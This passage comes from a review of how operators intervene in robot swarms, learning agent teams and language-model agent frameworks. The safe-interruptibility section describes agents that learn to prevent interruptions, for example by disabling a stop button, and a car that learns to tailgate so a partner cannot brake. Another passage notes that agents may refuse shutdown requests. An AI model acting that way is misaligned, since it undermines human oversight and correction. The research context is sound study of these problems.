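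The choice of leader also matters. In a line of ten drones that sense only the drones next to them, holding one near the middle brings the others into agreement about three times as fast as holding one at the end. However, the departure of the drone near the middle would also split the line most evenly, so an operator should steer it only within its neighbours' range.

Sycara distinguishes tacit leaders, which neighbours treat like any other robot, from explicit leaders, which they recognise. The held drone is a tacit leader. An explicit leader sends a marker with its value, and robots that receive both pass them on instead of averaging over their neighbours. In one example, the explicit method took 20 iterations to reach the whole swarm and the tacit one took 4,000. Explicit leadership also follows the operator's intention more accurately, but it spreads mistakes as quickly as correct commands.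 Tacit leadership tolerates errors better and adapts more closely to local conditions, because each robot still averages over several neighbours.

A swarm's leader can be an outsider. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had 24 people herd 25 simulated animals into a pen using a robot "sheepdog" that the animals avoided. People either steered the dog with a joystick or told it to circle left, circle right, drive or stop, in which case it worked out its own path. To drive the flock, the dog stayed on the far side of the flock from the pen, at a distance equal to the flock's radius plus a margin, to avoid running into the animals and scattering them.

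People penned about 20 animals in 90 seconds with the commands and about 10 with the joystick, and they rated the commands as less work. The commands worked better because the program accounted for the shape of the whole group, which people with a joystick had to judge themselves. Even so, 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 wanted a combination of the two, for example so that they could take over when the flock split. Loosely bound flocks sometimes split, and a single straggler could shift the calculated centre of the flock and mislead the dog. Yadav and colleagues therefore left groups of one or two animals out of the calculation.

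Two studies gave people a task that depended on knowledge the robots lacked. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), operators used a tablet to mark dangerous areas unknown to a swarm searching for a target. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi (2025) had 31 people guide a swarm to a target past scattered, moving or spreading hazards. At least one robot got closer to the target in 98% of the tasks, and more than half the swarm survived in nearly 94%. The first criterion is easy to meet, and neither result is compared with that of an unaided swarm. But an operator who marks a hazard, like one who corrects a vehicle's score in an auction, leaves the robots to work out the response, so no robot has to pull its neighbours along or lose contact with them.

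## Interrupting one agent while the team is learning

Unlike robots in a swarm, which react to a steered neighbour by fixed rules, robots that learn can change their rules, because an interruption to one robot becomes part of the experience its teammates learn from. If an operator interrupts one robot often enough, its teammates may pick up a new habit and keep it after the interruptions stop.

### How a partner affects what an agent learns

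In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually comes to prefer the actions that have earned the most. Q-learning, a common method, stores an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. In the simplest case, where the situation never changes, it updates the estimate after each reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a))

With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by choosing at random.

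When agents share an environment, the reward for one agent's action also depends on what the others do. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of learner. An independent learner records only its own action and the reward, so its reward estimate for each action averages over whatever its partners did. A joint-action learner observes everyone's actions and keeps a separate estimate for each combination.

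### Two robots that stop lifting together

Suppose robots A and B are clearing rubble. Each earns 10 if they lift a slab together, and either can earn 6 by clearing small debris alone. A robot that tries to lift without its partner earns 0. Both are independent learners and have learned to lift together.

The operator then starts interrupting A in half of the joint attempts because people are walking past. Lifting now earns B an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is less than the 6 it can earn alone, so B stops lifting. Any interruption rate above 40% would have the same effect.

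When the interruptions end, B may return to lifting if A still tries to lift, because three successful trial lifts raise B's estimate from 5 to about 6.4, enough for B to switch back. But while B works alone, A earns nothing by trying to lift, and five failures in a row lower A's estimate from 10 to 5.9. Both robots then work alone. Lifting is the better choice for either robot only if the other lifts more than 60% of the time, and occasional exploration falls far short of that. The pair therefore keeps earning 12 per round instead of 20, even though the interruptions have ended.

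Claus and Boutilier found a similar trap without an operator. In their penalty game, two agents have three actions each. Two of the matching pairs earn 10 and a third, safe pair earns 2, but the agents are penalized if each chooses an action from a different good pair. With a penalty of 100 and a partner that is still choosing at random, each good action appears to be worth −30 and the safe action about 0.7, so the agents almost always settle on the safe pair and stay there. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) cites a similar 2022 result for another family of learning methods, which stay at a stable equilibrium, good or bad, once they start close enough to it.

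### Safe interruptibility for one learner and for several

Early research on the problem concerned the interrupted agent itself. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to prevent them, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) addressed this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* by defining a safely interruptible agent as, roughly, one that learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa, a related method, can easily be adapted to have it. In tasks with several steps, Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best action that could follow it, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, which may be the interruption.

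El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that giving every agent such a method does not protect a team. In their example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely. When snow makes braking necessary, Adam no longer dares to brake because Bob's car is too close. Bob's car learned this entirely from the interruptions of Adam's car, without ever being interrupted itself. A malicious passenger could use the same effect to teach another car dangerous behaviour.

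The single-agent definition depends on a best policy, but in a team the best policy for each agent depends on the others, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of single learning steps. Let θₜ be the probability that an agent obeys an interruption at step t. Two conditions must hold for every possible pattern of interruptions:

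1. θₜ can rise towards 1 while the agents still try every action in every situation infinitely often.
2. Given all agents' current estimates, the situation and the action, the probabilities for an agent's next estimate do not depend on θ.

In symbols, the second condition is:

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Robot B violates it, because its estimate for lifting is more likely to fall the more often A obeys an interruption.

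The first condition requires agents to ignore some interruptions while they learn. One schedule that satisfies it is θₜ = 1 − c′/log t, with exploration declining at a similar rate. If c′ is 1, an agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. The researchers designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. Even so, a robot should do this part of its learning in a simulator, because it will sometimes ignore its stop button.

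### Teams that can see one another's actions

Joint-action learners meet the definition if they explore enough and use what El Mhamdi and colleagues call a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if neither the update nor the recorded experience depends on θ once the joint action is known. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not. The proof also assumes that every agent sees the full situation and everyone's actions, and that there are finitely many situations, each reachable from every other.

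If B is such a learner, it stores 10 for "both lift" and 0 for "B lifts, A stands still". Interruptions change how often each combination occurs but not its value.

But B still has to predict what A will do. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners predict from past frequencies, so if A lifted in 50 of 100 attempts, B again calculates that lifting is worth 5 and works alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and write that the definition should extend to anything an agent's choice depends on.

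B recovers more easily than an independent learner because it can see A trying to lift even while B works alone. After the interruptions stop, 26 more attempts by A raise the frequency above 60%, and B returns. A has seen B lift 100 times out of 100, so it would keep trying for 66 rounds, which is long enough for B to return. The drawback is the number of combinations to learn. Ten robots with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions in every situation, which is why many teams use independent learners.

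### Discarding interrupted experience

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove with a small game that independent Q-learners do not meet the definition. Two agents earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same one of two actions, and interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. If the second agent currently prefers 1, the first agent's choice of 0 succeeds only when the second explores, happens to pick 0 and does not obey an interruption. The probability of this is (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the exploration rate. With ε at 0.2, it is 10% without interruptions and 5% if θ is 0.5, and the first agent cannot tell why its reward has changed.

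Their remedy is to signal to the agents at the end of each step, before they update their estimates, whether the operator interrupted any of them. The signal need not identify which one. If there was an interruption, every agent discards that step's experience. B then learns only from attempts in which A was free to lift, and its estimate stays at 10. With this signal, a neutral rule and enough exploration, independent learners also meet the definition.

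Discarding experience slows learning, especially in large teams. If an operator interrupts each of ten robots independently in 10% of steps, only 35% of the steps are free of interruptions and can be kept.

Discarding interrupted attempts can also mislead the team if the operator interrupts because of how an attempt is going. In the researchers' model, the decision to interrupt does not depend on the outcome of the step, and they warn that deleting experience according to its outcome makes that outcome seem impossible. Suppose slabs slip in half of all lifts and the operator stops A whenever one does. The discarded attempts are then the bad ones, and B learns that lifting always earns 10. Discarding is safe when the reason for the interruption is unrelated to the outcome, such as people walking past.

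Even a correct estimate can lead to a poor choice while the interruptions continue. The table shows B's average reward per attempt, depending on what B knows about them:

| What B knows | What B learns to do | While A misses half the attempts | After the interruptions stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Work alone | 6 | 6, if A has given up too |
| Afterwards, that A was interrupted | Lift | 5 | 10 |
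| Beforehand, that A will be unavailable | Lift only when A is available | 8 | 10 |

El Mhamdi and colleagues' signal corresponds to the second row. It preserves the habit of lifting, but B does slightly worse until the interruptions stop, so the signal is worthwhile only if the interruptions are temporary. An operator who can announce an interruption in advance avoids this trade-off.

The definition also does not guarantee that a team will settle on the better of two stable habits. Interruptions can still push agents into some situations more often than others, which the researchers note may favour one habit over the other. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, and covers only agents that store their estimates in a table. Most current systems use neural networks, which may learn too much from the situations that interruptions lead to. The researchers suggest training such networks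 mainly on experience gathered long after the last interruption, but did not test this.

### Research since 2017

Few later papers seem to study interrupting teams that learn. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) takes a model of whether an agent will let a human switch it off and extends it to two agents, but leaves the effect of learning to future work. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) applies the idea of interruptibility to language-model agents and notes that few studies deal with several agents reasoning together.

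Research on single robots often keeps data from human takeovers instead of discarding it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, HIL-SERL, that stores takeovers both as demonstrations and as ordinary training data. This makes sense for the robot being controlled, because the person is showing it how to do the task. But its partner may wrongly learn from the same takeover that the robot can already do what the person did. A team might therefore need to keep a takeover in the controlled robot's records and delete it from the others'.

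An interruption can also disrupt an agent that has finished learning. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone whose program keeps a running memory of recent observations. During an override, the memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the program did not choose, and collisions become more likely after it regains control. The best design that gave the program information about the interruption had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions and 69% fewer mission failures caused by interruptions. The study involved one drone avoiding other traffic, so it did not test how an override affects the memories of teammates.

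### Guiding one agent to coordinate the group

If one agent's behaviour changes what the others learn, an operator can also use it to improve the team. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two logistics companies share a warehouse. Each can organise the space well or move its goods fast:

| | B organises | B moves fast |
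|---|---|---|
| **A organises** | 9 each | A gets 3, B gets 6 |
| **A moves fast** | A gets 6, B gets 3 | 5 each |

The 9–9 and 5–5 outcomes are both stable. B does best by organising whenever A organises more than 40% of the time, so guiding only A can move both companies to the better outcome.

The researchers analyse such cases with multi-agent influence diagrams, which show each agent's decisions, the information available for them and the rewards that follow. From a diagram they derive a relevance graph, in which an arrow runs from one decision to another if an agent needs to know how the first will be made to make the second well. Without guidance, the arrows between A and B run both ways, so two agents that learn separately may settle on choices that do not match. If A receives guidance, the arrows run only from A to B, so A can learn from the guidance and B can learn from A.

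Their method, pre-strategy intervention, adds a small neural network to the chosen agent. The network receives the agent's observations and a measure of how well it is following the guidance, and its output feeds into the agent's decision-making. The agent also earns an extra reward for following the guidance, while its teammates are rewarded only for the shared task. Training aims to maximise the guidance's causal effect, which is how much it raises the probability of the desired outcome compared with no guidance. The researchers prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, an optimal form of guidance exists and is at least as good as no guidance, but they do not prove that training will find it.

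They tested the method in two simulated settings, with five runs for each result:

- Three agents had to spread out to three landmarks without colliding. The chosen agent earned extra reward for approaching a particular landmark.
- Two agents played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The chosen agent learned a convention that human players use, such as warning a partner who holds a valuable 5. It lost a point if it gave a different hint while the partner had a 5 and did not know it.

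In the landmark task, independent learners with one guided agent did about as well as agents trained together by a central program, and in Hanabi they did as well or better. Guiding every agent gave similar task scores in the two-player game, but the agents followed the convention less well. With four players, guiding one agent produced significantly higher scores than guiding all of them or none.

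Part of the advantage may come from the convention, since two of the competing methods had no access to it. A fairer comparison is with an agent that had the same extra reward but not the added network. It also learned the convention, but its team did notably worse at the task. The guided teams' gains were clearest over teams whose agents each trained their own network, while teams whose agents shared one set of weights often did about as well.

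### Why guidance helps where interruptions do harm

Liu and colleagues' results suggest some reasons for the difference, although they did not test interruptions. The fixed landmark was an arbitrary choice, and the task did not require one. They think it helped because it made one agent's movements predictable, so the others could arrange themselves around that agent. Random interruptions make an agent less predictable. If an operator stopped company A from organising in more than 60% of rounds, company B would do better to move fast, and the same influence would lead both companies to the worse outcome.

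Liu and colleagues could also choose which agent to guide, whereas an operator has to stop whichever robot is in danger. In one test, one of the three agents moved five times as fast as the others. Guiding one of the slower agents helped the team somewhat more than guiding the fast one. The researchers attribute this to the two slower agents' difficulty coordinating with each other, which guiding the fast agent did not solve.

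The guidance was also present at every step of training, which lasted two million steps in the landmark task, and the teammates kept learning throughout. An override usually comes later, when teammates have already adapted to the robot's normal behaviour and may no longer be learning. A convention can also fail under new conditions. When the researchers added noise to the Hanabi players' information only after training, the guided agent no longer followed its convention significantly better than an unguided agent did.

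One guided agent may not be enough for a large group, just as an operator may need several leader robots to move a swarm quickly. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies how many agents a planner has to make more willing to take risks before a population settles on the better of two equilibria. In populations that would otherwise settle on the worse one, the required share does not shrink towards zero as the population grows. A planner would therefore have to change roughly a hundred times as many agents in a population a hundred times as large. Liu and colleagues' results with two to four agents may therefore not carry over to large teams.

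## How people intervene in teams of language-model agents

In a team of language-model agents, each agent's decisions come from a large language model that responds to the agent's context, the text given to the model at that moment. The models are not usually retrained while the team works, but a user can redirect one agent just by adding an instruction to its context. Its teammates do not see that instruction.

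### What the agents share

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one such team. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, and agent teams are an experimental feature that users have to switch on. One agent, the lead, divides the job into tasks and starts the others. The team shares:

- a task list, which shows whether each task is pending, in progress or completed, and which tasks must wait for others;
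- a mailbox for each agent, so that any agent can message any other by name;
- the project's files, because, as Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* explains, teammates do not get separate working copies.

Each agent's context is private. A new teammate loads the project's general instructions and the lead's assignment, but not the lead's conversation with the user. If the user spends half an hour explaining to the lead why prices must be exact, the teammates get only the parts of that explanation that the lead includes in their assignments.

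When an agent finishes, it automatically sends the lead its final answer. If it stops because of a technical error, the lead gets the error message. An agent can't message the whole team at once, so to share news with everyone it has to write to each teammate separately. None of these channels automatically copies a user's private instruction to the rest of the team.

### Messaging, interrupting and stopping one agent

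A user can open any teammate's transcript and message that teammate directly. Pressing Escape in the transcript interrupts the agent's current work, and pressing "x" on a selected teammate stops it. All three actions are overrides because they bypass the lead and the task list.

The user can also ask the lead to shut an agent down. The lead sends a request, which the agent can accept or refuse with an explanation. For example, an agent halfway through a database change might refuse because stopping would leave the data unusable. But the agent first finishes its current request or tool call, which can take a while, so this method does not suit an agent that is deleting the wrong files.

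An agent that a user stops may start again if the lead has not been told about the stop. According to Anthropic, when the lead messages a teammate that is no longer running, Claude Code can bring the agent back with its saved conversation and deliver the message as its next prompt. If this also applies to agents that the user stopped, the lead could restart one simply by requesting a status update. When a user reopens a saved session, however, teammates that ran inside the main terminal do not come back, and the lead may message agents that no longer exist. The rewind command doesn't restore them either, whereas the tool by Epperson and colleagues returns every agent to an earlier point.

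The task list can also leave agents waiting. Agents can't claim a task until every task it depends on is marked complete. They sometimes forget to mark their finished work, which keeps the dependent tasks blocked. Anthropic advises users to check whether the work is done and correct the list themselves, or to have the lead nudge the agent.

### A changed data format

Suppose a user asks a team to build a small online shop. The back-end agent writes the program that returns the total for an order, the test agent writes tests for it, and the front-end agent builds the checkout page. In every assignment, the lead specifies that totals are in dollars and look like 19.99. The test agent can start at once because the format is settled, but the front-end agent has to wait for the back end.

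While reading the back-end agent's transcript, the user remembers that the payment company accepts only whole cents. The user interrupts the agent and tells it to return 1999 instead.

| Time | What happens | Shared task list |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Work begins | Back end and tests in progress, page pending |
| 10:10 | User tells the back-end agent to use cents | No change |
| 10:15 | The back end returns 1999 | No change |
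| 10:20 | Test agent finishes; its tests pass against a sample total of 19.99 | Tests completed |
| 10:30 | Back-end agent finishes | Back end completed, page available |
| 10:45 | Front-end agent finishes a page that shows $1,999.00 | Everything completed |

Every entry in the list is accurate, and the front-end agent waited for the back end as the dependency required. But the dependency specifies only the order of the tasks. The override broke a different constraint, that all three agents must use the same format.

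The front-end agent might have noticed the change if it had read the new code. The test agent might have noticed if it had tested the real program instead of a sample. It would then have expected 19.99 and received 1999, with nothing in its context to show that the change was deliberate. The test agent might have asked the back-end agent why. But since the agents share their files, it might also have changed the program back to dollars to fix the apparent error, which would have reversed the user's order.

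Wang and Liu (2026) give a similar hypothetical example in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*. An order system marks an order as "cancelled" both when the customer cancels and when the payment times out. The developers then introduce a separate status, "expired", for timeouts. If a back-end agent adds the new status while another agent updates the software that customers' programs use, the two may rely on different definitions of "cancelled". Each agent's work can be correct under its own definition but fail when combined with the other's. The example shows that agents can conflict over the meaning of a word as well as over a number.

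### Passing the change on

The user could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence asking the back-end agent to tell the other two about the change. Claude Code reports a message as sent only once it is in the recipient's mailbox, so the sender finds out if delivery fails. But the recipient may still not take a delivered message into account in time. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, points out that an agent works from a snapshot of its context. It cannot take in anything new while it is generating a response unless the software interrupts or restarts it.

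A relayed message also has less authority than the original. Claude Code tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session, not from the user. The test agent can treat "totals are now in cents" as information, but if a teammate tells the test agent that the user has allowed it to delete old orders, that does not count as permission. This prevents an agent that was denied permission for an action from getting a teammate to do it. It also means a user who has given permission must confirm it directly.

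The change is less likely to get lost if the user makes it in something the whole team uses. For example, the lead could add a task for converting the tests to cents and make the checkout page depend on it. Developers can also attach a script, called a hook, that runs whenever an agent tries to mark a task as completed and can block the change in status. A hook that ran the tests against the real back end would have found the mismatch at 10:20, before work on the page began.

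### LangGraph: the rest of the run waits

In Claude Code, the other agents keep working when a user interrupts one of them. Teams that developers build with a general toolkit may behave quite differently. In LangGraph, the developer arranges the work as a graph of nodes, each of which can be an agent. Nodes that are ready at the same time run in parallel as one step. A node can call the "interrupt" function to request input from a person. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the program then saves its state and waits indefinitely.

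The wait also affects nodes that don't need the answer. In the forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, started by MSJavaScript, a respondent tested this with one branch that waited for an answer and an independent branch of two nodes. The first node of the independent branch ran because it belonged to the same step as the question, but the second ran only after the answer arrived. The respondent warned that independent work in the same run would not continue during a six-hour wait. Work that has to continue during the wait needs a separate run.

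If several agents ask questions at once, answering one question may not restart the agent that asked it. In a test with three pending questions, the program accepted each answer individually, but the follow-up work started only after the last one. The saved state still listed all three questions after one had been answered. An operator's screen based on that list would show an answered question as open.

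When the run resumes, the interrupted node starts again from its beginning. If the back-end node creates a trial order and then asks which format to use, it will create a second trial order after the question is answered. LangChain recommends placing such actions after the question or making them safe to repeat. Developers can also wrap them in LangGraph tasks, and LangChain says the program retrieves the results of these tasks from storage when it resumes. A task that had started but not finished may still run twice, according to the forum respondent. LangChain also recommends that programs check prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, because the agent's information may be out of date.

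The longer wait helps consistency because a person can edit the graph's shared state during the pause, and every later node that reads the format from there will get cents. A test node that ran in the same step as the question would still have used dollars, but no further work would build on its result until the person answered.

These pauses happen only where the developer has put them. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution at any time*, a LangGraph user reports finding no built-in way to stop a run at an arbitrary moment and send a new message. The user instead cancelled the run from outside and found that the saved conversation was missing some content.

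### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's Agent Framework also works in steps. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* warns that no agent can go on to the next step until every agent in the current one has finished, so one slow agent holds up the rest even if their work is unrelated. It suggests combining a branch's successive steps into one so that the branch doesn't have to wait between them.

When an agent needs an answer from a person, it sends its question outside the workflow, and Microsoft's framework routes the answer back to that agent. Microsoft's *agent_framework Package*, a reference with class names from an earlier version, lists one run state in which new work can still start while questions are unanswered, and another in which the workflow is idle with questions still unanswered. Agents that don't need the answer can therefore continue. An agent that spends an hour reasoning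 may delay its teammates more than one that waits an hour for a person.

In the Python version, a separate piece of code receives the answer, so the code that asked the question doesn't have to run again. If the developer restores a saved workflow, the workflow sends any unanswered questions again. The answer still goes to only one agent. To tell the others about a new format, the developer must have that agent send them a message or write the format to Microsoft's shared state, which several parts of a workflow can read and change.

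The OpenAI Agents SDK, another toolkit, has one active agent at a time in each run. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, that agent can hand the conversation to a specialist, which then becomes the active agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that the run pauses when an agent wants to use a tool that needs approval, such as one that cancels an order. The application receives the request and the saved state, and a person or an automatic policy approves or rejects the request. The tool has not yet run, so an approved action first happens when the run resumes.

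An agent can also use another agent as a tool. If the inner agent needs approval, the request appears on the outer run, according to OpenAI's guide *人机协作* ("human–machine collaboration"), and the application has to resume that run. A developer who wants several agents to work side by side can start separate runs, but then the application has to pass on any decision that affects the other runs.

| Framework | What pauses | Other parallel agents | On resuming | Who is told |
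|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code teams | The agent the user interrupts | Keep working | The user's next message starts a new turn | That agent; others only if somebody passes it on |
| LangGraph | The whole run, after the current step | Finish their step, then wait | The interrupted node starts again | The program that started the run |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The work that needs the answer | Can continue | The answer goes to the agent that asked | The outside program, then that agent |
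| OpenAI Agents SDK | The whole run | Only in separate runs | The approved tool runs | The application |

None of these designs is best for every override. If the user wants to correct a spelling mistake on the checkout page, stopping the whole run wastes the other agents' time. If the user is about to change the format of every total, the test agent should wait too. Claude Code relies on the user to tell these cases apart, but the user may not know what the test agent depends on.

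### Through the lead or directly to the agent

A user who sends every change through the lead adds a step for the agent concerned but may save time for the rest of the team. Suppose each agent reads a new message when it finishes its current step, two minutes later on average, and the back-end agent needs another 20 minutes for its task. The change to cents would then reach the agents after these times:

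| The user tells | Back-end agent | Test and front-end agents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the back-end agent | 2 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The lead, which tells everybody | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| The back-end agent, and asks it to tell the others | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Each agent separately | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

In the first row, the back-end agent reports to the lead after 22 minutes. The lead reads the report two minutes later and takes another two minutes to write to the others. This assumes that the back-end agent mentions the new format in its report. If it doesn't, the others may never find out.

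The lead can also keep the rest of the plan consistent by updating the task list and rewriting assignments for agents that have not started yet. If the user doesn't tell the lead about the override, the lead may work against it. For example, a lead that still has dollars in its context may compare the finished parts, conclude that the back end is wrong and tell the agent to change it back. Sending the lead a copy of the instruction would prevent this.

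But the lead is a language-model agent too, and it may leave out a detail when it rewrites an instruction. "Use whole cents for all totals" could reach the test agent as "update the total format". Anthropic also warns that the lead sometimes starts doing tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, or decides too early that the team has finished. The user cannot make another agent the lead during the session.

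Direct access gives the user a much better view of the details. The user in the example noticed the problem with the payment company only by reading the back-end agent's transcript, and the lead's summary might not have mentioned how the program stored a total. But with many agents, nobody can read everything. Hildebrandt warns that if agents produce more than people can inspect, people are left with a poor monitoring task. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates for most jobs.

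It therefore makes sense to read transcripts directly but to decide who should receive each instruction based on what it affects. If the user only wants the back-end agent to add up the prices faster, a direct message is enough, because the other agents need only the total. A change to the format should also go to the lead, or to every agent that uses the format. Anthropic recommends a single agent, or helpers that report to one agent, for work with many dependencies.

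### Marking outdated contexts

Even a careful user cannot always tell which agents rely on the old format. Wang and Liu propose treating this as context invalidation, in which a change to an agreed fact invalidates the contexts based on the old version. In the shop example, the software could have recorded which version of the format each agent last read. At 10:10, that record would have exposed the conflict by showing version 2 for the back-end agent and version 1 for the test agent.

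Hildebrandt describes related mechanisms for a nuclear power plant, where several language-model agents would advise the operators in shared chat rooms without controlling the plant. A group discussing procedures could assume a pump is available after the group watching the alarms has found that it isn't. The proposed software records when each agent last received new context and when it last got a result from a tool. If the plant's state changes while an agent is preparing an answer, the software can cancel the answer or mark it as outdated. The groups also compare their conclusions at regular intervals.

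Operators can send a message to every agent or to a single specialist. Messaging every agent is useful when they want several independent opinions, but several agents may then answer at once, before seeing one another's replies. Messaging one specialist avoids this but leaves the others uninformed until the next comparison. An agent with nothing to add sends an explicit "pass" message, so that operators don't mistake a crashed or overloaded agent for one that agrees.

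A similar reply would help after an override. If the software asked every agent whether the change to cents affected its work, the front-end agent could answer no because it had not started, and the test agent could answer that its sample total was now wrong. The user's screen would show each agent as unconfirmed until it replied. The extra messages would take time and computing power, so a team would probably want them only for changes to something that several agents share.

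## Measured effects of intervention in language-model teams

The online shop is an invented example, so it cannot show how often changing one agent spoils the others' work. Most experiments on this use software to change what one agent reads or sends mid-run. They usually record whether the team got the right answer, but seldom what happened to the other agents.

### Hints to a simulated doctor

Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated medical consultations with five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questions a patient agent for ten turns, can order tests from a third agent, and may then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. The fifth agent, which follows a script and has access to the correct diagnosis, gives the doctor a hint, such as to consider skin cysts, when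 the doctor's leading diagnosis has just changed sharply. No human took part, despite the study's title, so the study measures the effect of automated hints.

Without a hint, the final diagnosis was right in 50% of cases. Correct hints raised this to 56%, or to 60% if they included reasons, and wrong hints lowered it to 48%. If this test used the same 50 cases as the researchers' test of biased hints, the team got only one fewer diagnosis right with wrong hints than with no hint.

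The study's abstract gives different figures, a gain of up to 40% from correct hints and a loss of up to 6% from wrong or biased ones. The loss matches the worst of nine biased hints, an overconfident one that lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. But the harm can be much greater. In a test with 25 less stable cases, wrong hints during the patient interview lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%. The largest gains come from comparisons with a baseline of only 19%. One test used 21 cases in which the doctor had strayed far from the right diagnosis, which left a lot of room for improvement. Another reportedly used 25 cases, but no whole number of correct diagnoses out of 25 makes 19%, so its baseline probably came from the 21-case test. The main test is therefore a better guide to the usual gain.

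The hints also affected how the doctor worked with the other agents. After wrong hints, the doctor ordered more tests and disagreed more often with the specialist. After correct hints, it was more likely to settle on a diagnosis early and sometimes skipped the specialist, so even a correct hint can remove a check that the team would otherwise have had.

A team can also limit how far a bad input spreads. The planning agents in *RELIC* stopped using shared principles that later results did not support. This reduced the damage from misleading principles but did not eliminate it.

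### Repairing runs that had failed

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, edited only runs that had already gone wrong. Most of their tests used Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The procedure is automatic:

1. A language model splits the record of a failed run into trials, each consisting of a plan and the steps that followed from it.
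2. For each trial, it guesses which step caused the failure.
3. It rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent at that step.
4. The team runs again from there, three times per edit.

| Tasks | Edited trials | Runs that succeeded after the edit | Trials with an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA), mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
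| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Mathematics (GSMPlus), with a different team | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported |

The agents and the debugging model all ran on GPT-4o. Each failed task in the first three rows had about three edited trials, so the percentages of successful runs are not the share of tasks rescued.

Many results were inconclusive because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the browsing agent received a new instruction to go straight to the bottom of an article. It had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the references. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the same kind of edit solved three tasks that had been inconclusive. An operator who redirects an agent can run into the same problem if the agent has no means of following the instruction.

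Two existing methods, in which a model criticises the team's final answer and the answer is then revised, solved none of the 26 GAIA tasks of mixed difficulty that the team had failed. The comparison favours editing at the point of failure, but it leaves out rerunning the same steps, which sometimes succeeds by chance. Every edited run had already failed, so the experiment could not show whether editing harms runs that are going well.

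### Steering at every handoff

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests automated intervention in a team that answers search questions. The team's five agents have fixed roles and pass work along in order. A separate steering agent, which runs on the small open model Qwen3-8B, reads the messages between them. It can add a note of guidance or reject a message, so that the sender has to try again.

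The researchers compared an untrained steering agent with one that had learned from results. During training, it tried several interventions at the same point in a task, and the software compared the outcomes with those of leaving the agents alone. Scores measure how closely the answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Steering | Average score | Change | Interventions per task | Agent turns per task |
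|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49 | – | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, about a quarter of turns | 41.44 | −1.04 | 3.37 | 13.5 |
| Trained, about a quarter of turns | 46.39 | +3.90 | 2.67 | 10.4 |
| Untrained, every handoff | 35.34 | −7.14 | 10.19 | 24.1 |
| Trained, every handoff | 47.83 | +5.34 | 6.00 | 11.9 |

The untrained agent lowered scores mainly on simple questions. When it steered at every handoff, the score on one set of single-fact questions fell from 48.7 to 28.6, while the score on a set that requires combining several facts rose from 38.8 to 42.8. A team that needs only one fact often finds it early, so further intervention adds little and may lead the team to revise a good answer. Even the trained agent lowered the score on the single-fact set, to 45.2.

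Untrained steering raised the average score by 1.84 points when the researchers applied it to one agent working alone. This result is not directly comparable with the team result, because the steering agent in the single-agent test intervened only about once per task and could see each step of the work. The difference might still mean that teams are easier to disrupt. In the DEFACTO fire simulations, human input similarly helped small teams but could harm larger ones.

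### Keeping track of a partner's work

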